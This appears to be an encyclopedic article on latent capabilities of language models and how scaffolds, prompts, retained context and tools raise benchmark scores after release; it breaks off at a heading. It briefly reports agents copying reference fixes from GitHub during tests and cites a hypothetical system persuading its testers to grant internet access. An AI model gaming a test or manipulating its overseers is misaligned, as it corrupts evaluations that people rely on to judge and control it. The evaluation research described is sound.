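# Latent capabilities of language models revealed after release by scaffolds, tools, prompting and fine-tuning

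## What a capability score measures and what it can miss

A latent capability is something a language model could already do with the right instructions, software or tools, but that no test has yet shown. The idea comes from AI evaluation, the field that measures what AI systems can do. Companies and government institutes test a model before release, partly to learn whether people could use it to do harm. After release, users may write better instructions for the model, connect it to tools, let it work for longer or train it a little further. Its measured performance often rises as a result, sometimes without any change to the model itself.

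Experiments are needed to determine how large these rises are and how well a test before release could have predicted them. Understanding the experiments requires some vocabulary and a clear idea of what a score measures.

### From weights to an agent

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. Software first cuts the input text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a list of tokens, the function returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling procedure turns those scores into probabilities and picks the next token, which is added to the end of the list, and the cycle repeats. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call, counting both the prompt and the reply.

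On its own, a language model produces only text. To build an agent, which can take actions, developers wrap the model in a scaffold, or harness, which is code that assembles the prompts, stores notes, runs tools and determines when to stop. A tool is any program the scaffold will run when the model's output calls for it, such as a command line, a web browser or a calculator. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, describes "scaffolding" as a fuzzy term that normally excludes changes to the network's internals.

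*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the parts work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The model keeps nothing between calls except what the scaffold puts back into the prompt, so the prompt grows with every round, and one request can lead to hundreds of rounds. When the prompt passes a certain length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it, a step called compaction.

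Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on little data. It differs from the other factors that affect a score because it changes the model's weights. Those other factors make up the setup: the prompt, the scaffold, the tools, the token budget and the number of attempts.

### A score belongs to a model and a setup

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent's test score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness (or scaffold) H. Published results usually name M and leave out H. The paper's most striking example from public leaderboards is Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. The model solved 45.9% of the tasks under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. The six leading models all scored within 4.9 points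 of each other under the standardised scaffold, so changing the scaffold shifted one model's score by about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six.

Entries on public leaderboards differ in many ways, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled grid. They took three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and gave each the same 100 tasks, twice, in three harnesses. The minimal harness didn't retry failed tool calls or check the work. The improved one compressed the context and retried failures. The full one added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and rollback to earlier states. The cells give the percentage of tasks solved.

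| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness shifts a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness shifts the score by 2.5 to 5. The harness accounts for 7.8 times as much of the variance in scores as the model does. The study's design explains much of that ratio, because it selected nearly equal models and its minimal harness lacks features that most working products have. Zhang and colleagues also count six cases out of a possible nine in which a change of harness reverses the order of two models, but three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one solved attempt in 200. The grid shows that the harness can affect scores more than the model does when the models are close, but it provides little evidence of how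 often this happens.

A larger experiment found much smaller differences between scaffolds. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the SWE-bench Pro tasks and ran three models on all 642 of them in three scaffolds that programmers use. Scores differed between the best and worst scaffold by only 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but Inkling's ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Part of the contrast with the smaller grid is probably a ceiling effect, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve more than 95% of these tasks in every scaffold. Kimi K3 also used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, a gap that could have led to different scores under a tighter token budget. Dan and colleagues report every result for a "system",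 meaning a model, a reasoning-effort setting and a scaffold together.

How much the scaffold matters also varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similar the rankings of the same models on the same tasks are under different scaffolds. Agreement ranges from 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, although the lower figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). Plain question-and-answer tests are less sensitive. The Decoder reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, depending on the configuration. But the test has only 198 questions, and Epoch AI, in *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025), found that repeat runs of a single implementation vary on a similar scale. Epoch AI's general view is that prompts now matter little for reasoning models on simple tests, while scaffolds matter a great deal for agents.

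No standard correction converts a score under one setup into a score under another. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that leaves out how testers elicited the performance as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### What makes a capability latent

The informal definition at the start can now be made exact. Let S(W, c) be the score that weights W reach on some task under setup c. Let T be the collection of setups that testers have tried and F the collection of all feasible ones. The weights have a latent capability on that task when

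max S(W, c) over F > max S(W, c) over T.

Elicitation means searching F for a setup, or a light fine-tune, under which the model does as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual methods: prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, choosing the best of several candidate answers, an agent scaffold, and several copies of the model that criticise one another. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score the same model reaches after better elicitation. Nobody can search all of F, so, chance variation aside, an observed gap is only a lower limit on how much capability was latent.

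*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) offers three notions of capability that help to clarify what "feasible" means. All three rest on affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities that an AI system has for affecting the world.

Absolute capabilities cover everything a system could do given any hypothetical affordances. A chatbot that no computer is running still has the absolute capability to converse. Contextual capabilities cover what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system able to browse the web does not have that contextual capability without an internet connection. Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with affordances it could obtain for itself from its current position. For example, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers but, given a browser,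 could find a calculator on the web.

A test in one setup measures contextual capability. Absolute capability covers "any hypothetical affordances", including ones that nobody could build, so it is too broad to describe what the test missed. Latent capability lies between the two. A user may reveal it by writing a better scaffold, or the agent may reveal it by fetching a missing tool itself. A sealed test environment can hide what either change would reveal. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a very capable system with only a text terminal, which might persuade its testers to give it internet access. Its reachable capabilities would then be large even though its contextual ones looked small.

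Sharkey and colleagues count system prompts and attached databases as parts of the system, so for them a new prompt can produce a system with new absolute capabilities. The definition above holds the weights fixed and counts the prompt as setup, so under it the same prompt reveals a latent capability. The two descriptions classify the same facts differently. Holding the weights fixed is more convenient here because the weights stay constant after release while users change everything around them.

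The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from what they take to be the working assumption of most machine-learning researchers, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some background conditions. They object that definitions like this count accidental successes as capabilities. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

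Their repair adds a condition. A model is able to do X if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever X is the aim that best explains its output. They call this "trying" to do X, without meaning that the model has intentions. To check whether a model is trying, they propose varying the prompt. The output should change when the evaluator alters something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, but stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter, such as replacing the plus sign with the word "plus". The obedient "57" fails the first check. An evaluator would discard outputs that fail, check whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest, and repeat this under several sets of conditions.

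On Harding and Sharadin's account, training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly lowers how often it tries them, while its success rate when it does try stays about the same. If so, a refusal during a test is poor evidence that the model is unable to do the task. Filters that block a model's output similarly hide an ability the model still has.

They acknowledge an awkward case for their own account. If refusal training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, most people would want to say that the ability had gone, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. They suggest a possible amendment, which requires that the model be likely to take some other action that would bring about X. They also accept that behaviour alone cannot always settle which aim best explains an output, and that evaluators may have to look inside the network. Sharkey and colleagues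 reach the related conclusion that tests of behaviour can show that a system has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

### Hard cases

The definition needs testing on cases where it is unclear how much credit the weights deserve for a success. The simplest case is a scaffold that contains the answers, which Dan and colleagues encountered in an earlier round of their work. Their agents had internet access, and on 351 of the tasks it solved, a leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub, where the software projects publish their code. On those tasks the weights supplied only the skill of finding and copying a fix that the setup made available. Harding and Sharadin's check would be to pose a problem whose answer the model cannot look up. Blocking GitHub came close to that, and the model still solved 237 of the 351 tasks. Copying had therefore inflated the score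 by 114 tasks, but an auditor who struck out every copied solution would have missed the model's real ability to solve the other two thirds.

Models can also memorise answers during training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software tasks, after finding that models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training, and that models which had seen them were more likely to succeed. Blocking network access during the test does not prevent this. Only problems that were not in the training data can distinguish a model's ability to fix software from its recall of memorised fixes.

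A harder case is a model that cannot reliably add six-digit numbers itself but calls a calculator and reports the result. Its answer changes when a digit changes but not when the question is reworded, so the output passes the behavioural check. The model recognises that a sum is needed, writes the call correctly and reports the result faithfully, but the calculator does the arithmetic. Whether this reveals a latent capability depends on how the task is defined. The ability to return correct sums with tools was latent in the weights, but the ability to add reliably without them was not. Anyone who wants to know what people could do with a released model will usually care about its performance with tools, because users will have tools too.

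More elaborate software can reduce the weights' contribution to a score almost to nothing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) sorts test setups by how much of the work the harness does. When the harness performs every critical step and the model only fills in slots in a template, average scores are highest and different models tie. When the model has to do everything, differences between models appear, but a weak model may fail at a mechanical chore such as copying out the records and look as if it had made a bad decision. Substituting a much weaker model is therefore a simple check on a score, because if the score doesn't drop, it mostly reflects the setup.

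With enough random attempts and a perfect checker that picks out any correct one, a system can succeed even if the model's weights contribute nothing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines pass@k as the likelihood of at least one correct solution in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which picks every token at random whatever the question. If a program like that guesses a four-digit code, it has one chance in 10,000 each time, so it is practically certain to succeed at least once in a million attempts.

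But suppose the only correct answer is a line of computer code 20 tokens long, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. UNIFORM's chance per attempt is 1 in 10^100, and a million attempts raise it only to about 1 in 10^94. A language model that produces the right line once in a million tries would have a 63% chance of finding it in a million attempts. The model's weights have cut the search from about 10^100 attempts to about 10^6, and repetition does the rest. A large number of attempts therefore does not by itself discredit a success, which is better compared with what blind guessing would achieve in the same number of attempts. Whether so many attempts are practical depends on how the answers are checked. A test suite can pick one working program out of a million, but nobody has a perfect automatic checker for business plans, so a person would have to read them all.

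Lastly, a model might lose an unfamiliar game, then win once the prompt explains the rules. If the task was to play well under known rules, the ability was already latent in the weights. If the task was to work out the rules by playing, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games whose scores appear in the next section, the prompt gave away what the model was being tested on. Many useful prompts fall between these two cases. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt partly serve to get the model to attempt the right task, while a request to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it does. Prompts can also supply information the model lacks. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model with no skill in cyberattacks, which might gain some from a manual for hacking software.

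It seems reasonable to count the manual as part of a feasible setup, but not the copied GitHub fix. Someone who did not know the answer could have supplied the manual, the calculator, the checker or a published set of rules, but nobody could supply the fix for a bug that no one had yet fixed.

### Under-equipped tests and later gains

The same model weights can get different scores on two tests for two reasons, which people often confuse. One test may have been under-equipped, meaning that its setup was weaker than the one ordinary users had on the day of release. Or the higher score may reflect a later gain, meaning an improvement from a setup that nobody had until after release.

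Claude Opus 4.5's two scores on SWE-bench Pro show how a test can under-equip a model. Claude Code was already on the market when Anthropic released the model, so paying customers could get more out of it from the first day than its standardised score of 45.9% suggested. The test was built to compare models on equal terms, so this is not a flaw, but the score was not an upper limit on what the model could do.

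Anthropic gives a more dramatic example from CORE-Bench, where the same model's score rose from 42% to 95%. A researcher had found that the grading rejected "96.12" when the answer key held 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that no one could reproduce exactly. Anthropic fixed these bugs and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. Because the 53-point rise includes the effects of both changes, we can't tell how much came from the setup and how much from marking correct work as correct.

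Clear examples of later gains are harder to find. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) refers to numerous cases in which people drew out latent capabilities, sometimes long after a model's first release. Zhang and colleagues cite a likely example. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and in April another group published an automated method for improving harnesses, which raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. The later gain is only the amount by which 77.0% exceeds what the model would have scored with the best harness anyone had in March, which may not have been the one that scored 69.7%.

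Testers can fix an under-equipped test by using more time, money and skill to match the setups users already have. To guard against setups that do not exist yet, they need a forecast or a safety margin. Some cases fall in between, such as a scaffold that a few specialists had at release but ordinary users did not. AISI points out that malicious users differ widely in technical skill, expertise and computing power, so whether a setup is adequate depends partly on which users the tester has in mind.

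Published records often don't show whether a higher score reflects a later gain or an under-equipped original test. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. If an older model gains points under the new version, that could be a later gain, or Epoch AI could have been catching up with scaffolds already in use. *Frontier Lag* gives reason to look for a similar gap in academic papers, where publication delays, limited access to models and thin reporting can all leave the tested setup behind the available one. To tell a later gain from an under-equipped test, readers need to know when the developer released the model, when the better setup first existed, and what the best alternative was at release. The following sections mark each study as showing an under-equipped test or a later gain, or as leaving the question open.

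## Prompts and the context a model keeps

The prompt is the easiest part of a setup to change. In 2022, researchers raised some models' arithmetic scores by 30 to 60 points by changing only the prompt. Developers have since trained models to do by default what those prompts asked for, and rewording the prompt now gains little on the same arithmetic. But an agent's prompt also contains a record of what the agent has done so far, and changing what is kept in that record can still change a score by more than 60 points.

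### Writing out the steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to the solved problems in a prompt. Putting a few solved problems before the question was already common practice, but they usually gave only the answers. One test question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after an example that gave only the answer. After the same example with its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

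A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that a model could do much of this without examples. They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it write out its reasoning. Then they fed the question and reasoning back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and read off the result. The table shows their results as the percentage of correct answers on two sets of maths word problems, MultiArith and the harder GSM8K.

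| Model and prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-davinci-002, question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Same, eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Same, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Same, eight examples with working | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| Google's PaLM 540B, examples with answers only | – | 17.9 |
| Same, examples with working | – | 56.9 |

Written steps help because a language model's output becomes part of its input. A model that answers at once has to choose the first digit of its answer in a single pass through the network. If it writes "23 − 20 = 3" first, it can use the 3 in later passes, and only an easy sum remains.

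Wei and colleagues tested other explanations for the benefit by changing what the model wrote before its answer. When it wrote only a row of dots, which gave it extra computation but no content, it did about as well as when it answered directly. It also did about as well as that when the reasoning came after the answer, so the examples were not helping only by bringing out relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped on one-step and two-step problems but hardly at all on GSM8K, where the hard part is turning the story into an equation. They also read 50 solutions in which one model had reached the correct answer, and found sound reasoning in 48.

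The technique revealed a latent ability only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and sometimes scored lower than without it. Kojima and colleagues also found no gain on easy arithmetic or commonsense questions.

One of Kojima and colleagues' commonsense results shows how a badly prompted baseline can create a false gain. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step prompt appeared to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% almost certainly means that many replies contained no usable yes or no. When the researchers changed only the phrase that asked for the final answer, the baseline rose to 54.3% and the gain disappeared.

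Further rewording improved scores only slightly. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automated search for a better phrase. The best phrase found kept the instruction to work step by step and added that the purpose was to be sure the answer was right. It raised the MultiArith score from 78.7% to 82.0% and the GSM8K score from 40.7% to 43.0%.

Whether these count as gains made after release depends on the comparison. Kojima and colleagues tested their phrase in April and May 2022 on a model that OpenAI was already selling, but that model scored higher with the worked examples from January. The phrase made the ability easier to reach without raising the best known score. The worked examples are a better candidate for a gain after release, since OpenAI had introduced the GPT-3 family in 2020, although the version in the table is a more recent fine-tune.

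Current models no longer need to be asked to reason step by step. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of machine reasoning, reports that researchers outside OpenAI introduced chain-of-thought prompting, and that OpenAI developed the idea internally and then sold it as a model called o1. OpenAI now trains its models to write private reasoning before they reply or call a tool, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

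### Where elaborate prompts stop helping

More detailed instructions could stop helping or even become harmful if a model already reasons step by step. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) reports such a reversal and calls it the "prompting inversion". Khan tested three OpenAI models on GSM8K problems with three prompts. The first was the bare question, and the second asked for step-by-step reasoning. The third and most elaborate described the model as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and instructed it to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, without outside common sense. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

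| Model, as Khan names it | Problems | Question only | Step by step | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 100 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| gpt-4o | 100 | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| gpt-5 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| gpt-5 | 1,317 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

The evidence for this reversal is weaker on gpt-4o than on the strongest model. On gpt-4o, the rules won by four problems out of 100, with one attempt at each, which could easily be chance. On the strongest model, the step-by-step prompt beat the rules by 31 problems out of 1,317, which is much less likely to be chance. Even there, the rules did no worse than the bare question.

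According to Khan, the rules stop a weaker model from adding its own assumptions but make a stronger one read ordinary English too literally. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than a phone that is one year old. Under the rules, the strongest model calculated that Ben's phone was three years old instead of two.

Khan's examples from gpt-4o are less convincing. One asks for the next term of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, where the differences are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The step-by-step prompt gave 17, which continues the pattern, but Khan counts it as an error because his answer key has 18. In another supposed failure of the step-by-step prompt, the model reached the right answer.

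It is also unclear which model produced the "gpt-5" results. Khan gives its full identifier as "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Either the identifier is wrong or he tested something other than the released GPT-5. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that some strong OpenAI model did worse with a list of rules than with a one-line request, on school maths it already solved about 95% of the time. It doesn't cover harder problems or other kinds of prompt, such as telling a model that a problem can be solved.

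### The ARC-AGI-3 games

The effects are much larger when a task is long and the scaffold has to select which earlier context the model sees again. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026.

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must work them out by acting and watching what changes. Games have several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public completed it the first time they played it.

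The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, rewards solving levels in few actions. If an AI system completes a level in *a* actions and the human baseline is *h*, the level earns (*h*/*a*)², with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so a system that matches the baseline on the first five and fails the last gets 15/21, or 71%. The benchmark score is the average over all games, so a score of 38% does not mean that the system finished 38% of the games.

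The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Scores on different sets are not interchangeable, and accounts differ on which sets are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set.

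### What the standard harness discards

On each turn, ARC Prize's standard harness sends the model a short instruction, the earlier frames and replies, and the newest frame. The model reasons privately, then writes a visible reply that ends with an action. The harness plays the action and adds the visible reply to the history, but discards the private reasoning. On the next turn, the model can read its past moves and any notes in its replies, but not the plan behind those moves, so it has to interpret the game again from that record.

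The harness also drops the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters, so the model loses its early moves as well as the reasoning behind them. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history can hold at most 42 frames.

OpenAI's alternative uses retained reasoning, which includes the private reasoning from earlier turns in each new request, and compaction, which summarizes the older history instead of deleting it. A rule from level 1 can therefore still be available in level 5 if the summary includes it. OpenAI observed that its model spent less time reasoning before each move once it no longer had to work out the game again, and that it followed more coherent strategies.

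### Scores with and without the lost context

In July 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The model scored 13.3% in the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and used about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

Sol's score on the semi-private games in the standard harness was lower, at 7.8%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* places this figure next to the 38.3%, which makes the settings appear to raise the score fivefold. When both scores come from the same games, the rise is almost threefold.

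ARC Prize then ran its own comparison on the semi-private games with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the context features that a model's developer supplies, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gives the score and cost at every level of reasoning effort, which controls how much private reasoning the model writes.

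| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Adapter score (%) | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

The usual headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, takes the best score from each harness, although the two scores came from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the standard harness and almost none in the adapter, where every score is close to 100%. ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once, so differences of a point or two within the adapter column mean little.

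Besides scoring better, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times faster on the 167 combinations of game and effort that both harnesses solved across the public and semi-private sets.

Oddly, Astra did better in the standard column with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to put its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. The same row suggests that retained reasoning cannot explain the whole gap. If "none" really does switch private reasoning off, there was no reasoning to retain, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must have produced the 61-point rise.

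### Which losses matter

OpenAI and ARC Prize each changed several things at once. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate the effects of such changes by testing Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. He ran the two harnesses and two intermediate versions. The standard harness also tells the model to include in its reply any information to carry forward, and he removed that instruction in one of the versions. Each cell gives the score from one run of one game.

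| What the harness does | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops old turns, invites notes (standard) | 18.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Summarises old turns, invites notes | 100 | 100 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Summarises old turns, no invitation | 18.1 | 100 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Summarises and retains reasoning, no invitation (adapter) | 100 | 100 | 14.3 | 73.0 | 71.8 |

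Replacing deletion with a summary closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses without retained reasoning. When Lencevicius stopped inviting the model to write notes, the summary closed only 43% of the gap, and retained reasoning closed the rest. Notes and retained reasoning may therefore partly substitute for each other, since both carry the model's conclusions forward.

These shares are rough. The standard harness scored 58.2 and 18.1 in two runs of the same game, and choosing a different run for one other cell would cut the share due to retained reasoning from 57% to 35%. Lencevicius also picked games where the published gap was already large.

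His other experiment tests when losing a message matters. He built short synthetic tasks in which a model sees a fact early and needs it later to choose among ten options. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna succeeded in all 200 episodes with the full history, and again in all 200 when the harness dropped the early turns but let the model look the fact up. When it could not look the fact up, it succeeded in 15, about what guessing would give. The design almost guarantees that last result, so the model's full recovery when it could look the fact up is more informative. A small Anthropic model showed the same contrast, with 200 successes when it could look the fact up and none when it could not.

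Inviting gpt-6-luna to take notes raised its success only from 7.5% to 28.5% when it had no way to look the fact up. The model used the fact every time its notes contained it, but they contained it in only 21.5% of episodes.

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a player that has forgotten a rule can sometimes rediscover it by experiment, but every experiment uses up actions and lowers the score. Deleting context should therefore hurt scores most in long games. In the published runs on all 25 public games, Gemini 3.8 Flash with the standard harness cleared 39 of the 47 early levels it reached and 15 of the 26 from level 4 onward. With the adapter, it cleared 47 of 50 early levels and 63 of 75 later ones. These results fit the prediction but are weak evidence for it. Each run has at most one level that it reached and failed to clear, so the rates mostly reflect where runs stopped.

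Deleting the oldest turns can also cost more money than it saves. Model providers charge less for text that repeats the beginning of an earlier prompt, and deletion changes that beginning. In the synthetic tasks with gpt-6-luna, the shortened history used 10% to 16% fewer tokens than the full one but cost about three to four times as much. This may partly explain why the standard harness was so expensive for Astra.

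### Two views of a fair test

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a way to compare all models under the same minimal conditions. The harness supplies everything needed to solve a game but leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with that.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that with a harness researchers had built around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. A high score with a custom harness may mostly reflect what the researchers knew about the game.

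OpenAI responds that the standard harness doesn't test its models as they are used in practice. The company trains them to build on their earlier private reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, while the harness omits those settings.

The objection to custom software does not apply to retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no information about the games. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet made the same distinction in his reply to OpenAI, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he thought acceptable if testers report the settings and costs.

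The standard harness is also biased, because it favours models that put their conclusions in visible notes over models trained to rely on private reasoning. It differs from the human test too, since people remember what they were thinking between moves.

There is still a case for keeping the standard harness, because it separates models that score close to 100% with an adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports ARC Prize's results of December 4, 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Part of what the standard harness measures may be skill at taking notes, however. ARC Prize now labels and publishes both kinds of score.

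The labels matter when people compare models. Some coverage of Astra's launch set its 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that changes both the model and the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier story on this point and gives the standard-harness scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

This is mainly a case of a test that lacked features available to the released model's users. Retained reasoning and compaction were already running in ChatGPT and Codex, and developers could switch them on through OpenAI's programming interface, so OpenAI did not invent them in July 2026 to improve Sol's score. In July, OpenAI discovered how much of Sol's ability the official test had missed by leaving them out.

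## Tools and the design of the agent loop

A scaffold's tools determine which actions a model can take, and the design of its loop determines when the model plans, acts and checks its work. Estimates of how much these choices matter vary widely. Some controlled comparisons from 2026 found a difference of about one point between two scaffolds running the same model, while another found a difference of 28 points.

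### What a tool adds

A tool gives the model a new action. A model without tools can write a program but cannot run it to see what it prints. With a tool that runs code, it can read the output and correct a mistake it would otherwise have missed. With web search, it can look up facts it never learned.

Other tools only make an existing action easier. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold with separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files and for fetching web pages, along with bash, a command line that can do nearly all of this by itself. Without the file and web tools, models good with bash still worked effectively and cost much less to run, because they could combine several operations in one command, but models weak with bash did worse. The file tools also ran an automatic check on edited code, which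 may explain some of the difference.

Separate file tools can still help strong models on large jobs. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent writes a whole software project from scratch. Adding four file tools to a scaffold that had only bash raised the score by 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Giving agents a new action can also spoil a test. When the agents that Dan and colleagues tested had web access, they copied fixes from GitHub. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, saw the same behavior in 71% of early attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, so they discarded those runs and removed the agents' network access.

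### Three designs for the loop

Loop design changes how the model uses the actions it has. A loop can add planning before the model acts, review of what it has done, and recovery when something fails. In Fan and colleagues' scaffold, for example, the run continues after a command fails, and the scaffold returns the error message to the model as text so the model can try something else. The scaffold also inserts a reminder if the model keeps making the same call with the same arguments.

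There is also a theoretical reason to expect gains from a loop. According to *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a model that can carry out every step of a scaffold's procedure may still be unable to represent the whole computation.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three common designs. To see how they differ, suppose the question is how many more people live in one town than in another, to the nearest thousand.

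In the reason-and-act loop (usually called ReAct), the model writes a thought about what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. For a question about two towns, it might look up the first and read the figure before deciding to look up the second. The model alone decides when the answer is good enough to submit.

In the planner-actor-rater design, the same model plays three roles under different prompts. The planner reads the question and writes a short list of steps, but it has no tools and is not allowed to answer the question. The actor carries out the steps with tools and submits an answer. The rater judges whether the answer is correct and in the right format. If the rater rejects it, perhaps because the actor did not round the answer, the planner revises the plan and the actor tries again. The rater has no answer key, so it can catch only errors the model can recognise.

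The planner-then-executor design has two phases. The planner writes a detailed plan without using tools and restates the format the question specifies. The scaffold then gives the plan to an executor in a fresh prompt, and the executor follows it with tools. The work never returns to the planner, so a plan based on a wrong assumption may stay wrong.

### METR's study of GPT-4

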